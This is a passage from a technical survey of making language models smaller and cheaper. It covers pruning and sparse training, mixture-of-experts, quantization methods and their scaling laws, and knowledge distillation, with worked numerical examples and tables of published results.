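*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the full lottery ticket procedure takes too much compute to be practical for today's language models. Researchers have instead deleted weights gradually during a single training run.

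Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, did this with image models and with T5, a language model. They trained each model at full size for the first quarter of the run, deleted weights until the three-quarter mark, and trained what remained to the end. The loss followed

L = (a_S(1 − S)^(b_S) + c_S) · N^(−b_N) + (a_D/D)^(b_D) + c,

where S is the final sparsity, N the number of weights left, D the amount of data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Sparsity appears only in the factor in front of N. At a given sparsity, a sparse model is therefore equivalent to a dense model larger by a fixed multiple, however much data both have seen.

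The table gives that multiple for T5 and compares it with the compute used in training, which follows from Frantar and colleagues' formulas. All figures are relative to a dense model trained on the same data, with as many weights as the sparse model has left.

| Final sparsity | Size and training cost of an equally good dense model | Cost of sparse training if zeros are free | Cost if zeros are not free |
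|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.38 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 2.13 | 4 |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 3.63 | 8 |

At 75% sparsity, the finished model has less than half the weights of an equally good dense model, but training it takes practically the same amount of compute, even on ideal hardware. Sparse training takes slightly less compute than dense training at 50% sparsity, and more at 87.5%. In the regular patterns that chips can exploit, the size advantage hardly grows beyond 50% sparsity. An equally good dense model has 1.56 times as many weights as the sparse one when two weights in every four are kept, and 1.62 times as many when one is kept.

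Jin and colleagues found a simple rule that accounts for this. They trained models that started with 58 to 468 million parameters and finished with up to 80% of their prunable weights deleted. The final loss depended on the average number of parameters over the whole run:

L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E,

where N̄ is that average. Suppose a model starts with 100 million weights, ends with 20 million, and has 40 million on average. It reaches the same loss as a dense model that has 40 million throughout. Training costs are equal as well, because compute also depends on the average. The sparse model is only cheaper afterwards, when it runs with half the weights.

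On this evidence, training a large model and pruning it along the way takes as much compute as training a smaller dense one, but only if the count excludes multiplications by zero. Jin and colleagues' chips still performed those multiplications, so at 80% sparsity the real computation could be five times their figure.

When a trained dense model already exists, pruning it takes much less data than training a sparse model from scratch. Frantar and colleagues found that for image models at 50 or 75% sparsity, training from scratch took at least four times as much data as pruning. When they also counted the data used to train the dense model, training from scratch took only about a quarter as much as the two steps combined.

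### Sparse from the first step

Dynamic sparse training keeps the network sparse throughout but changes which weights are active. At regular intervals, the algorithm removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes and activates an equal number elsewhere, often at random. A bad initial mask then matters less, because the algorithm can replace it during training.

These replacements destabilize the training of language models. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced sudden jumps in the loss to the newly activated weights. Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales each weight's step by a running record of its past slopes. A new weight has no record, so with standard settings its first step is (1 − 0.9)/√(1 − 0.999), or about 3.2 times the learning rate. Starting new weights with smaller steps removed most of the jumps.

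*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in training compute. Its 500 training runs used between 0.5 and 2.6 billion unique tokens, repeated up to 16 times. At the best sparsity for each compute budget, sparse models matched dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training FLOP. Models with half their weights missing also benefited from repeated text for longer.

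This is the best evidence here that training dense language models wastes compute, but the setting puts dense models at a disadvantage. They gain less and less from repeated training on the same text, so the last small improvement takes a lot of compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 6,000 times as much text as the largest of these data sets contains. The FLOP count also excludes operations on the missing weights, although current chips rarely skip scattered zeros.

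### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Another possible sign of tickets in large models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training favours the attempts that score well. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared ten models before and after such training and found that only 5 to 30% of the weights had changed (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025). *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports a wider range of 8 to 64%, compared with 81 to 99.4% after fine-tuning on example answers.

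Rounding probably causes much of this sparsity. Developers usually store the weights in BF16, a 16-bit format too coarse to record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate near 0.000001, so a typical single step is almost a hundred times too small to be recorded. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) confirms that the gradients are not sparse. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) traces the sparsity in a 30-billion-parameter model to the conversion from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that more weights change as training continues.

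Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, ran a more direct test by training a random 1% of the weights in small Qwen 2.5 models with reinforcement learning and freezing the rest. They tried 20 random selections, and nearly all of the resulting models did as well as models with every weight trained, although any two selections had almost no weights in common. Performance collapsed only when they trained about 0.01% of the weights or fewer.

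But the other 99% of the weights were still in use. They held everything the model had learned before, and the computer also calculated gradients for all of them. Adewuyi and colleagues' method saves memory because the training algorithm needs records for only 1% of the weights. It suggests that a trained model can be adjusted by changing a small fraction of its weights, which is very different from building a model with few weights.

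### Mixture-of-experts training

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse from the first training step, and *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes the design as mainstream in industry. Each expert is an ordinary dense block, so chips can process it at full speed. The model also needs no permanent mask, because its router learns during training which experts to use for each token.

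A mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation per token in training and use, but not the memory needed. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter used, or 18 billion FLOP per token, a tenth of what a dense model with 30 billion parameters would need. Its weights take up 60 GB at 16 bits each, ten times as much as those of a dense model that uses the same computation per token.

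The best degree of sparsity is less clear. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that sparser models, with more total parameters and fewer active ones, can reach a lower loss at every compute budget tested. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* instead finds that models can be too sparse, and that about seven active experts is best. The success of these models is good evidence that dense models do more computation per token than they need to, but it isn't evidence that most of a dense model's stored weights are surplus, because experts that are idle for one token are used for others.

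### Finding the small network cheaply

There are about 2^125,000 ways to keep a tenth of LeNet's 266,000 weights, so specifying one mask takes up to 125,000 bits. Many different masks may work, which makes the search easier, but random ones fail at high sparsity. Frankle and Carbin suspected that their masks contained information about the task, since they came from repeated training on its data. The shuffling test fits that idea, because the choice of individual weights matters in masks made after training but not in those made before it.

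*No Free Prune* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that there may be a barrier to finding very sparse, trainable networks without first training the full network on data. It recommends that researchers focus instead on pruning during or after training. Some dense training first also helped in experiments on language models. Jin and colleagues varied how long they trained before pruning, and found that starting to prune after a quarter of the total compute gave the lowest loss in seven of eight cases, while pruning from the start did worse. Dynamic sparse training skips the dense phase, but on current chips most of its computational saving is still theoretical.

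## How few bits does each weight need?

Unlike pruning, quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Developers have usually released models with 16 bits per weight, which allows 65,536 different values. Four bits allow only 16 values, so quantizing to 4 bits means rounding every weight to one of them.

### Rounding a group of weights

Suppose an engineer wants to store the weights 0.07, −0.21, 0.33 and −0.70 in 4 bits each. The simplest method goes like this:

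1. Choose a scale. Four bits can represent the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so the scale is the size of the largest weight divided by 7, which is 0.70/7 = 0.1.
2. Divide each weight by the scale and round to the nearest whole number. This gives 1, −2, 3 and −7.
3. Store those four numbers, and store the scale once.
4. To use the weights, multiply back by the scale. This gives 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.7.
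5. Compare these with the originals. The errors are 0.03, 0.01, 0.03 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.0019.

No error can exceed half the scale, so a small scale keeps errors small. But a single large weight can require a larger scale. If a fifth weight of 7.0 shares the scale, the scale has to rise to 1.0.

| Original weight | Restored with scale 0.1 | Restored with scale 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
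| 0.07 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.21 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −0.7 | −1 |

The squared errors of these four weights now total 0.248, about 130 times as much as before, and rounding has in effect deleted three of the weights.

The usual remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale, so that an outlier harms only its own group. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, give 128 weights as the typical group size. *MobileMoE* (2026), a paper on models for smartphones, uses groups of 32. Smaller groups need more scales, which adds to the bits stored per weight. A 16-bit scale adds 0.125 bits per weight in groups of 128 and 0.5 bits in groups of 32.

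### The memory for 70 billion weights

| Bits per weight | Weights alone | With a 16-bit scale per 128 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | – |
| 8 | 70 GB | 71.1 GB |
| 4 | 35 GB | 36.1 GB |
| 2 | 17.5 GB | 18.6 GB |

At 16 bits the model needs at least two chips with 80 GB of memory each. At 8 bits it fits on one, with little room left for the text it is processing, and at 4 bits it takes up less than half of that chip's memory.

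Real files are somewhat larger because engineers leave some parts of the network at higher precision. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. Simon Willison noted that its files take up 1.03 TB, while those of its 4-bit successor, K2 Thinking, take up 594 GB. That is a drop from about 8 bits per weight to just under 5.

### Rounding with the inputs in mind

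Better methods try to preserve each layer's output rather than its weights. One of the most popular is GPTQ, which rounds the weights in turn and adjusts those it hasn't rounded yet to compensate. Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) trace GPTQ back to Optimal Brain Surgeon in *GSQ*. GPTQ's adjustment follows the same formula as in pruning, with the rounding error in place of the whole deleted weight.

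The two-weight unit from the pruning example had inputs of 10 and 2 for one token and 10 and 0 for the other. If rounding lowers w₂ by 0.1, GPTQ raises w₁ by 0.01. This halves the squared error in the output, from 0.04 to 0.02. GPTQ then rounds w₁ as well.

AWQ, another common method, uses calibration text to find the few weights that matter most because their inputs are large. It multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, so the scaling itself doesn't change their product. For example, the weight 0.33 above was rounded to 0.3, an error of 0.03. If it is first doubled to 0.66, it rounds to 0.7. Halving the input makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.35, so the error falls to 0.02.

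Activations, the numbers that flow between layers, are harder to quantize than weights. A chip can do its multiplications in 4 bits only if both are quantized, and the same huge activations that make magnitude pruning unreliable also force the scale up. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* that the main source of error was the input to the second table of weights in each feed-forward block. Keeping that input at 8 bits made the errors from activations and weights about equal.

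Another remedy is to spread each outlier over its neighbours. Multiplying the list (8, 0, 0, 0) by a suitable matrix with entries of ½ and −½ turns it into (4, 4, 4, 4), which is much easier to round. The program applies the same transformation to the numbers that the list will be multiplied by, so the two transformations cancel out.

### Quantizing after training or during it

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, distinguish three procedures:

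- Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model.
- Quantization-aware training rounds the weights whenever the model processes text during training, so that they adapt to being rounded. It doesn't make training cheaper, because the chip still multiplies at high precision.
- Low-precision training also rounds the activations, so the chip can do most of its multiplications in a few bits. This does make training cheaper.

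Rounding the weights would normally stop training. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere. Training programs avoid this by ignoring the rounding when they calculate the slope. They also keep a more precise copy of the weights, because most training steps are too small to change a 4-bit weight.

Low-precision training doesn't change the 6PD estimate of training compute either. The chip performs the same number of operations, but each one costs less.

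### Results for quantization after training

Chen and colleagues describe 8-bit weights and activations as nearly lossless. At 4 bits, large models lose little accuracy. *G²PTQ* (2026), which refines GPTQ, reports that quantizing the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model, lowered its accuracy on question answering by 0.33%. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the 4-bit version of the 120-billion-parameter Super kept a median of 99.62% of the original's accuracy across 36 benchmarks. Nvidia kept some parts of the model at higher precision and trained the quantized model to imitate the original.

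Below 4 bits, the method matters more. According to Dadgarnia and colleagues, simple methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which round each weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values, hit an "error wall" around 3 to 4 bits. More elaborate methods store one code for several weights, which is more accurate but harder to run efficiently. Their own method, GSQ, keeps the simple format but learns which value each weight should take. With 2-bit weights, its average score was 4.8 points higher than the best earlier simple method's on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.1 points higher on Llama 3.1 70B. It scored 1.3 and 1.7 points lower, respectively, than QTIP, the strongest elaborate method.

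GSQ also raised the average score of a publicly released 2-bit Qwen3-8B on three difficult exams from 50.0 to 56.3, without changing the file format. A poor result at 2 bits may therefore reflect the rounding method as much as the network. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 76 quantized models, also found that at the same number of bits, some kept nearly all their performance and others lost most of it, depending on the method, the task and the model size.

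### Models released in 4 bits

Some developers now train their models to work at 4 bits before releasing them. Moonshot applied quantization-aware training to the expert layers of K2 Thinking in the last phase of training, and reported all the model's benchmark results at 4 bits. According to the Kimi announcement, ordinary quantization often causes large performance losses in models that reason at length before answering. This fits the results on pruned models, which also did worse when they had to write out solutions.

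*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger example. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, and then used quantization-aware training to put most of the expert weights into a 4-bit format. On current chips this saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because the activations stay at 8 bits and the multiplication runs at 8-bit speed.

Neither developer's report compares the model with one trained identically but left at 16 bits. The two releases show that 4-bit models can be competitive, but not exactly how much performance they lose from the lower precision.

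### Training in 4 bits

Kumar and colleagues were sceptical about training in 4 bits. They trained small models with different numbers of bits and found that low precision had the same effect as fewer parameters. By their formula, a model trained entirely in 4 bits has to be more than four times as large to reach the same loss. They found that the best precision for a given training budget was 7 to 8 bits, with the saved compute used for a larger model.

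Nvidia has since trained much larger models mostly in 4 bits. Its format, NVFP4, can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, so the values are closer together near zero. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, while the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better on mathematics and 2.9 points worse on code, a drop Nvidia thinks may be noise.

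By the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, a 1.5% higher loss is equivalent to having about 18% fewer parameters. That is much smaller than the fourfold penalty Kumar and colleagues predicted. The difference probably comes from how Nvidia limited the damage. Kumar and colleagues used a single scale for each table of activations, while Nvidia used one for every 16 numbers. Nvidia also spread out outliers and rounded slopes up or down at random so that they were right on average. It kept 16% of the linear layers (the large tables of weights) at 16 bits, and found that training failed if all of them were in 4 bits.

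*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends this to a model with 550 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At three points during training, Nvidia copied the model and continued training the copy in 16 bits for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This is a weaker test than a full 16-bit run, because each copy had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching Ultra's predecessor to 8 bits late in training improved its loss but not its scores on tasks.

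All of these models keep higher-precision weights during training. Nvidia also evaluated the 12-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, so its scores show that 4-bit arithmetic was good enough for training but don't show whether the finished weights fit in 4 bits. Training as a whole also speeds up less than the multiplication does. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a gain of about 20% over 16-bit training.

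### Ternary and 1-bit weights

A ternary weight can only be −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. Each weight takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, so 70 billion of them would need about 14 GB. Multiplying by a ternary weight requires only an addition, a subtraction or no operation.

The best-known models trained this way from scratch are the BitNet series. Dadgarnia and colleagues note that BitNet's developers argue ternary training can be competitive with full precision, but Chen and colleagues say a gap remains. Kumar and colleagues point out that BitNet uses an unusual architecture and training schedule to keep training stable, so its results can't be compared directly with those of standard models. Also, only BitNet's weights are ternary, and weights tolerate rounding better than activations do. Earlier researchers showed that 1-bit weights can work in neural networks in general.

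Dadgarnia and colleagues also converted finished Llama 3.1 models to ternary weights, and these did better than the 2-bit models that earlier simple methods had produced. *Ternary Mamba* (2026) used quantization-aware training on a different kind of language model, and the model's perplexity fell from 21.67 after 102 million tokens to 20.65 after 307 million. The paper estimates that 1 to 10 billion tokens would be enough to match the 16-bit model, but it bases this on four data points. There is therefore much less evidence for ternary weights than for 4-bit weights, since developers have trained and released some of the largest open models at 4 bits.

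### Do better-trained models have fewer bits to spare?

A model trained on more text might store more information in the exact values of its weights, in which case rounding would do more harm. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training models with 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens and quantizing them afterwards. The increase in loss followed

δ = C · (D^0.51 / P^0.34) · e^(−b/0.59),

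where D and P are training tokens and parameters, as before, b is the number of bits left per weight, and C is a constant. Ten times as many tokens multiply the damage by 3.2, and ten times as many parameters divide it by 2.2. Each bit removed multiplies it by 5.4.

That last figure, 5.4, is about what simple rounding would produce. Going from 4 bits to 3 reduces the largest whole number from 7 to 3, so the errors grow by a factor of 7/3. Near a minimum, the damage is proportional to the square of the error, so it grows by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4.

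By this law, a model trained on ten times as much text needs about 0.7 more bits per weight to keep the damage from rounding the same. Beyond some point, extra training makes the quantized model worse, because that damage grows faster than the original model improves. At 8 bits, that point is too far away to matter in practice.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found nearly the same dependence on tokens in Pythia, a set of open models with published copies from throughout training. The researchers quantized copies of six models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 206 billion tokens. The damage grew as D^0.53, so ten times the tokens meant 3.4 times the damage. They modeled its dependence on the number of bits as a power, b^(−5.5), instead of an exponential. They predicted that 4-bit quantization would raise loss by 0.2 for a 70-billion-parameter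 model trained on about 17 trillion tokens and for a 405-billion-parameter model trained on about 48 trillion.

Quantization-aware training is much less sensitive to the amount of text. Chen and colleagues derived a law from 268 experiments on models with up to 595 million parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and checked it on larger models. The table compares the laws and applies each to Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, at 4 bits.

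| Law | When the rounding happens | Damage with ten times the tokens | Damage with ten times the parameters | Predicted rise in loss for Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | After training | × 3.2 | ÷ 2.2 | 0.40 |
| *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* | After training | × 3.4 | ÷ 1.7 | 0.40 |
| Chen and colleagues, weights only | During training | × 1.4 | ÷ 2.3 | 0.02 |
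| Chen and colleagues, weights and activations | During training | × 1.2 | ÷ 1.7 | 0.05 |

The last column is a large extrapolation, since Llama 3 8B was trained on over 70 times as much text as the Pythia copies and almost 600 times as much as Kumar and colleagues' models. A rise of 0.40 in loss would increase perplexity by about half, which is more than the increase from deleting half of LLaMA 7B's weights with Wanda. That seems too pessimistic, because Dadgarnia and colleagues describe people routinely running models on their own machines at 2 to 3 bits per weight.

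### Tokens or the learning rate?

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think the effect of more text in both post-training laws is actually an effect of the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, so a model trained on more tokens has often also been taking smaller steps. The researchers separated the two effects by quantizing saved copies of models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of training.

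One of these was SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. After an early rise, the damage from quantization stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens, then jumped when the learning rate fell at the end of training. The researchers also trained their own 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. Quantization did similar damage to all of them once the learning rate had come down, although under the law of Kumar and colleagues the damage should have more than tripled over that range.

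Their explanation involves the same second derivatives that pruning methods use. As the learning rate falls, the weights settle into a narrower valley, where the loss rises more steeply, so the same rounding error increases the loss more. Training with a higher learning rate made models easier to quantize, sometimes without increasing their loss before quantization. Averaging the weights from several points in training also helped.

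Kumar and colleagues had tried a different learning-rate schedule and still found that damage grew with tokens, but that schedule also lowered the rate steadily. The newer experiments are better evidence on this point because they cover far more text and vary the schedule separately. Tokens may still have some effect, since the damage still grew slowly in the smallest models. More training seems to leave fewer spare bits mainly when it ends in a narrow valley, and developers have some control over whether it does.

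The success of today's giant 4-bit models is weak evidence in the dispute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on only about 21 tokens per parameter, compared with almost 1,900 for Llama 3 8B, so even the pessimistic laws predict much less damage for it, although it is unclear whether to count all of its parameters or only the active ones. Its developer also included rounding in the training. Nemotron 3.5 Super started from a model that Nvidia had trained in 4 bits, and Kumar and colleagues found that models trained at low precision suffer less from later quantization. Small dense models trained on a great deal of text are a harder test, and SmolLM3 did better than the two laws predict.

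Models released in 4 bits also already have most of the memory saving. Cutting a 16-bit model to 2 bits reduces the memory its weights need to an eighth, but cutting a 4-bit model to 2 bits only halves it. Dadgarnia and colleagues have applied GSQ to Kimi-K2.5, a later trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, and call the results close to lossless, so even models released in 4 bits may have a little left to remove.

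## How much of a large model's ability can a smaller one learn from it?

Pruning and quantization keep at least part of the original network, but distillation can train a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the original (the teacher). Because the student only has to match those outputs, it can have a different design and start from random weights. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators.

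### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, the text supplies one right answer at each position, the token that actually came next. A teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the student also learns which wrong tokens were nearly right. Many of these probabilities are tiny, and Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called the temperature. A network first gives each token i a score z_i, then turns the scores into probabilities:

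q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", the vocabulary has only three words, and the teacher's scores are 6 for "sofa", 4 for "rug" and 0 for "moon".

| Temperature | sofa | rug | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher, with the loss −Σ p_i ln q_i, where p_i are the teacher's probabilities and q_i the student's. Take one student whose scores equal the teacher's and another whose scores for "rug" and "moon" are swapped. If the next word in the text is "sofa", ordinary training gives both a loss of 0.13, because both gave "sofa" a probability of 87.9%. At T = 2 the distillation loss is 0.71 for the first student, which is the lowest possible value here, and 1.16 for the second,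 so only distillation corrects the swap.

A higher temperature also shrinks the slope of the loss by a factor of T², so Hinton and colleagues multiplied the loss by T² to compensate. They got the best results when they added the ordinary loss with a small weight.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on MNIST's handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and one with about half as many weights made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another run, the smaller network's training images included no 3s. After its bias against answering "3" was corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, since the large network's probabilities had shown which other digits look a little like a 3. The comparison between 146 and 74 somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the large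 network had trained with safeguards against memorising its examples and on images shifted by a pixel or two, and the undistilled small network had neither advantage.

### Training on text from the teacher or the student

A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. The student learns less from each token because the text doesn't include the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens. But the method doesn't require access to those probabilities, and the two models can have different vocabularies. Anyone who can query a commercial model can try it, with or without the developer's permission.

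A student trained this way practises only on the teacher's writing. In use it has to continue its own, and one early slip can lead it into text unlike anything it has practised on. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answers. The teacher reads each answer and calculates how probable it would have found every token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for a token as

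ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, the reward is −1.61, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the reward is +0.47. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common version as scoring only the token the student chose. A version that takes more computation compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

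The method has its own weakness, because the teacher has to score text it would not have written. According to *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable further along the student's answer. Engineers can also use several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a set-up with one teacher per subject and a routing function that picks the teacher for each question.

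On-policy distillation also tends to give the student a narrower range than the older method. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it comes in two directions:

- forward: Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i), an average over what the teacher would write;
- reverse: Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i), an average over what the student writes.

Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities minimises the forward KL divergence, while on-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence. The student may be too small to copy the teacher exactly, for example when the teacher gives "sofa" and "rug" 49.5% each and "moon" 1%.

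| Student's probabilities (sofa, rug, moon) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favors the student that gives some probability to every answer, including the implausible one, while reverse KL favors the student that gives almost none to rugs. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) says that developers generally prefer reverse KL for models that write text, because it discourages output the teacher would find improbable. *Muted Distillation* (2026) adds that reverse KL does not penalize the student for dropping kinds of answer that the teacher covers.

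### When distilling beats ordinary training

The largest controlled study comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students started from random weights and learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The answer depends on which compute counts. By the 2P and 6PD rules, the total is about

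6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T,

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on and D_T the number the teacher trained on. The terms are the student's training, the teacher's reading of the same text, and the teacher's own training. For example, take a 1-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had 160 billion.

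| What counts | FLOP | Tokens the student could have had in ordinary training instead |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 100 billion |
| Also the teacher's reading | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 367 billion |
| Also the teacher's training | 9.9 × 10²¹ | 1.6 trillion |

Busbridge and colleagues found that, if the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training when tokens or compute are limited. With enough of either, ordinary training matches distillation and usually does better, because it can reach the best solution the student's size allows, while a distilled student reaches it only with exactly the right teacher. Larger students need more tokens or compute before ordinary training catches up.

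Once the teacher's training counts, distillation never wins. The best distilled student always had a higher loss than an ordinary model with the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues think this was to be expected, since otherwise learning from an imitation of the data would beat learning from the data. A developer that needs only one small model should therefore just train it. Distillation may pay if the developer wants several students or will use the teacher anyway, which is the usual position of a company with a large model to sell. (Whether a law should count the teacher's compute is a separate question.)

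These results concern loss on web text. They explain why earlier reports disagreed about distillation in pretraining, but they don't cover a finished model that learns one skill from a teacher, where distillation gives a much better return on compute.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues fitted this formula for the student's loss, L_S:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ.

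L_T is the teacher's loss, L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training, and any other letters not defined above are fitted constants. The first term is the loss of a student that imitates the teacher perfectly. Everything after the plus sign is the loss added by imperfect imitation. A larger student trained on more text imitates better, which makes the last bracket smaller.

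The factors in the middle grow as the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher lowers the first term and raises the second. Up to a point, the net effect is a better student. Beyond that, the teacher's probabilities are so hard to reproduce that the student ends up worse than it would have with a weaker teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also measured this directly and found that, in every case, the better the teacher was, the further the student's probabilities were from the teacher's.

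The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, although people often describe the problem as one of size. A small teacher trained on a lot of text can therefore be too good for a student, while a large one may suit it if barely trained.

A student can also beat a weak teacher. In one experiment from *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a teacher scored 32.4% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and its student scored 47.5%. But ordinary training gave 51.1%, so the weak teacher did not help in that experiment.

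### Distilled reasoning models

The best-known results come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, to write long chains of reasoning. It then used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning. The table gives scores on AIME (an American competition for strong high-school mathematics students), the MATH-500 problems, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). R1 itself scored 79.8 on AIME.

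| Model | AIME 2024 | Share of R1's AIME score | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 36% | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 70% | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 63% | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 87% | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 91% | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 88% | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
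| GPT-4o, undistilled | 9.3 | – | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

A student with a twentieth of R1's parameters scored 91% as high as R1 on AIME, a math competition. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of 2024, on AIME, but far below it on science and programming. The 14B Qwen student matched the 70B Llama student on AIME, so a student's earlier training seems to matter as much as its size.

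DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps it reached 47.0 on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled model. *DAPO* (2025) later reported 50 on the same test with half as many steps, which is still far below the distilled model. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a small mixture-of-experts model failed altogether, as the models fell into repetition when their answers got longer. Small networks can evidently hold much of this skill, but they have trouble learning it through reinforcement learning alone. Similarly, in the lottery ticket experiments, researchers could easily specify the small network only after training the large one.

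The amount of teaching matters too. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with Qwen models fine-tuned on about 1,000 worked solutions. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on the small set scored close to DeepSeek's student on MATH (87.0 against 91.4) but far below it on AIME (36.7 against 83.3). At 1.5 billion, it was far behind even on MATH (42.6 against 81.8). The AIME figures are rough, since one year's competition has only 30 problems, and the same paper gives DeepSeek's 7B student 36.7 where DeepSeek reported 55.5.

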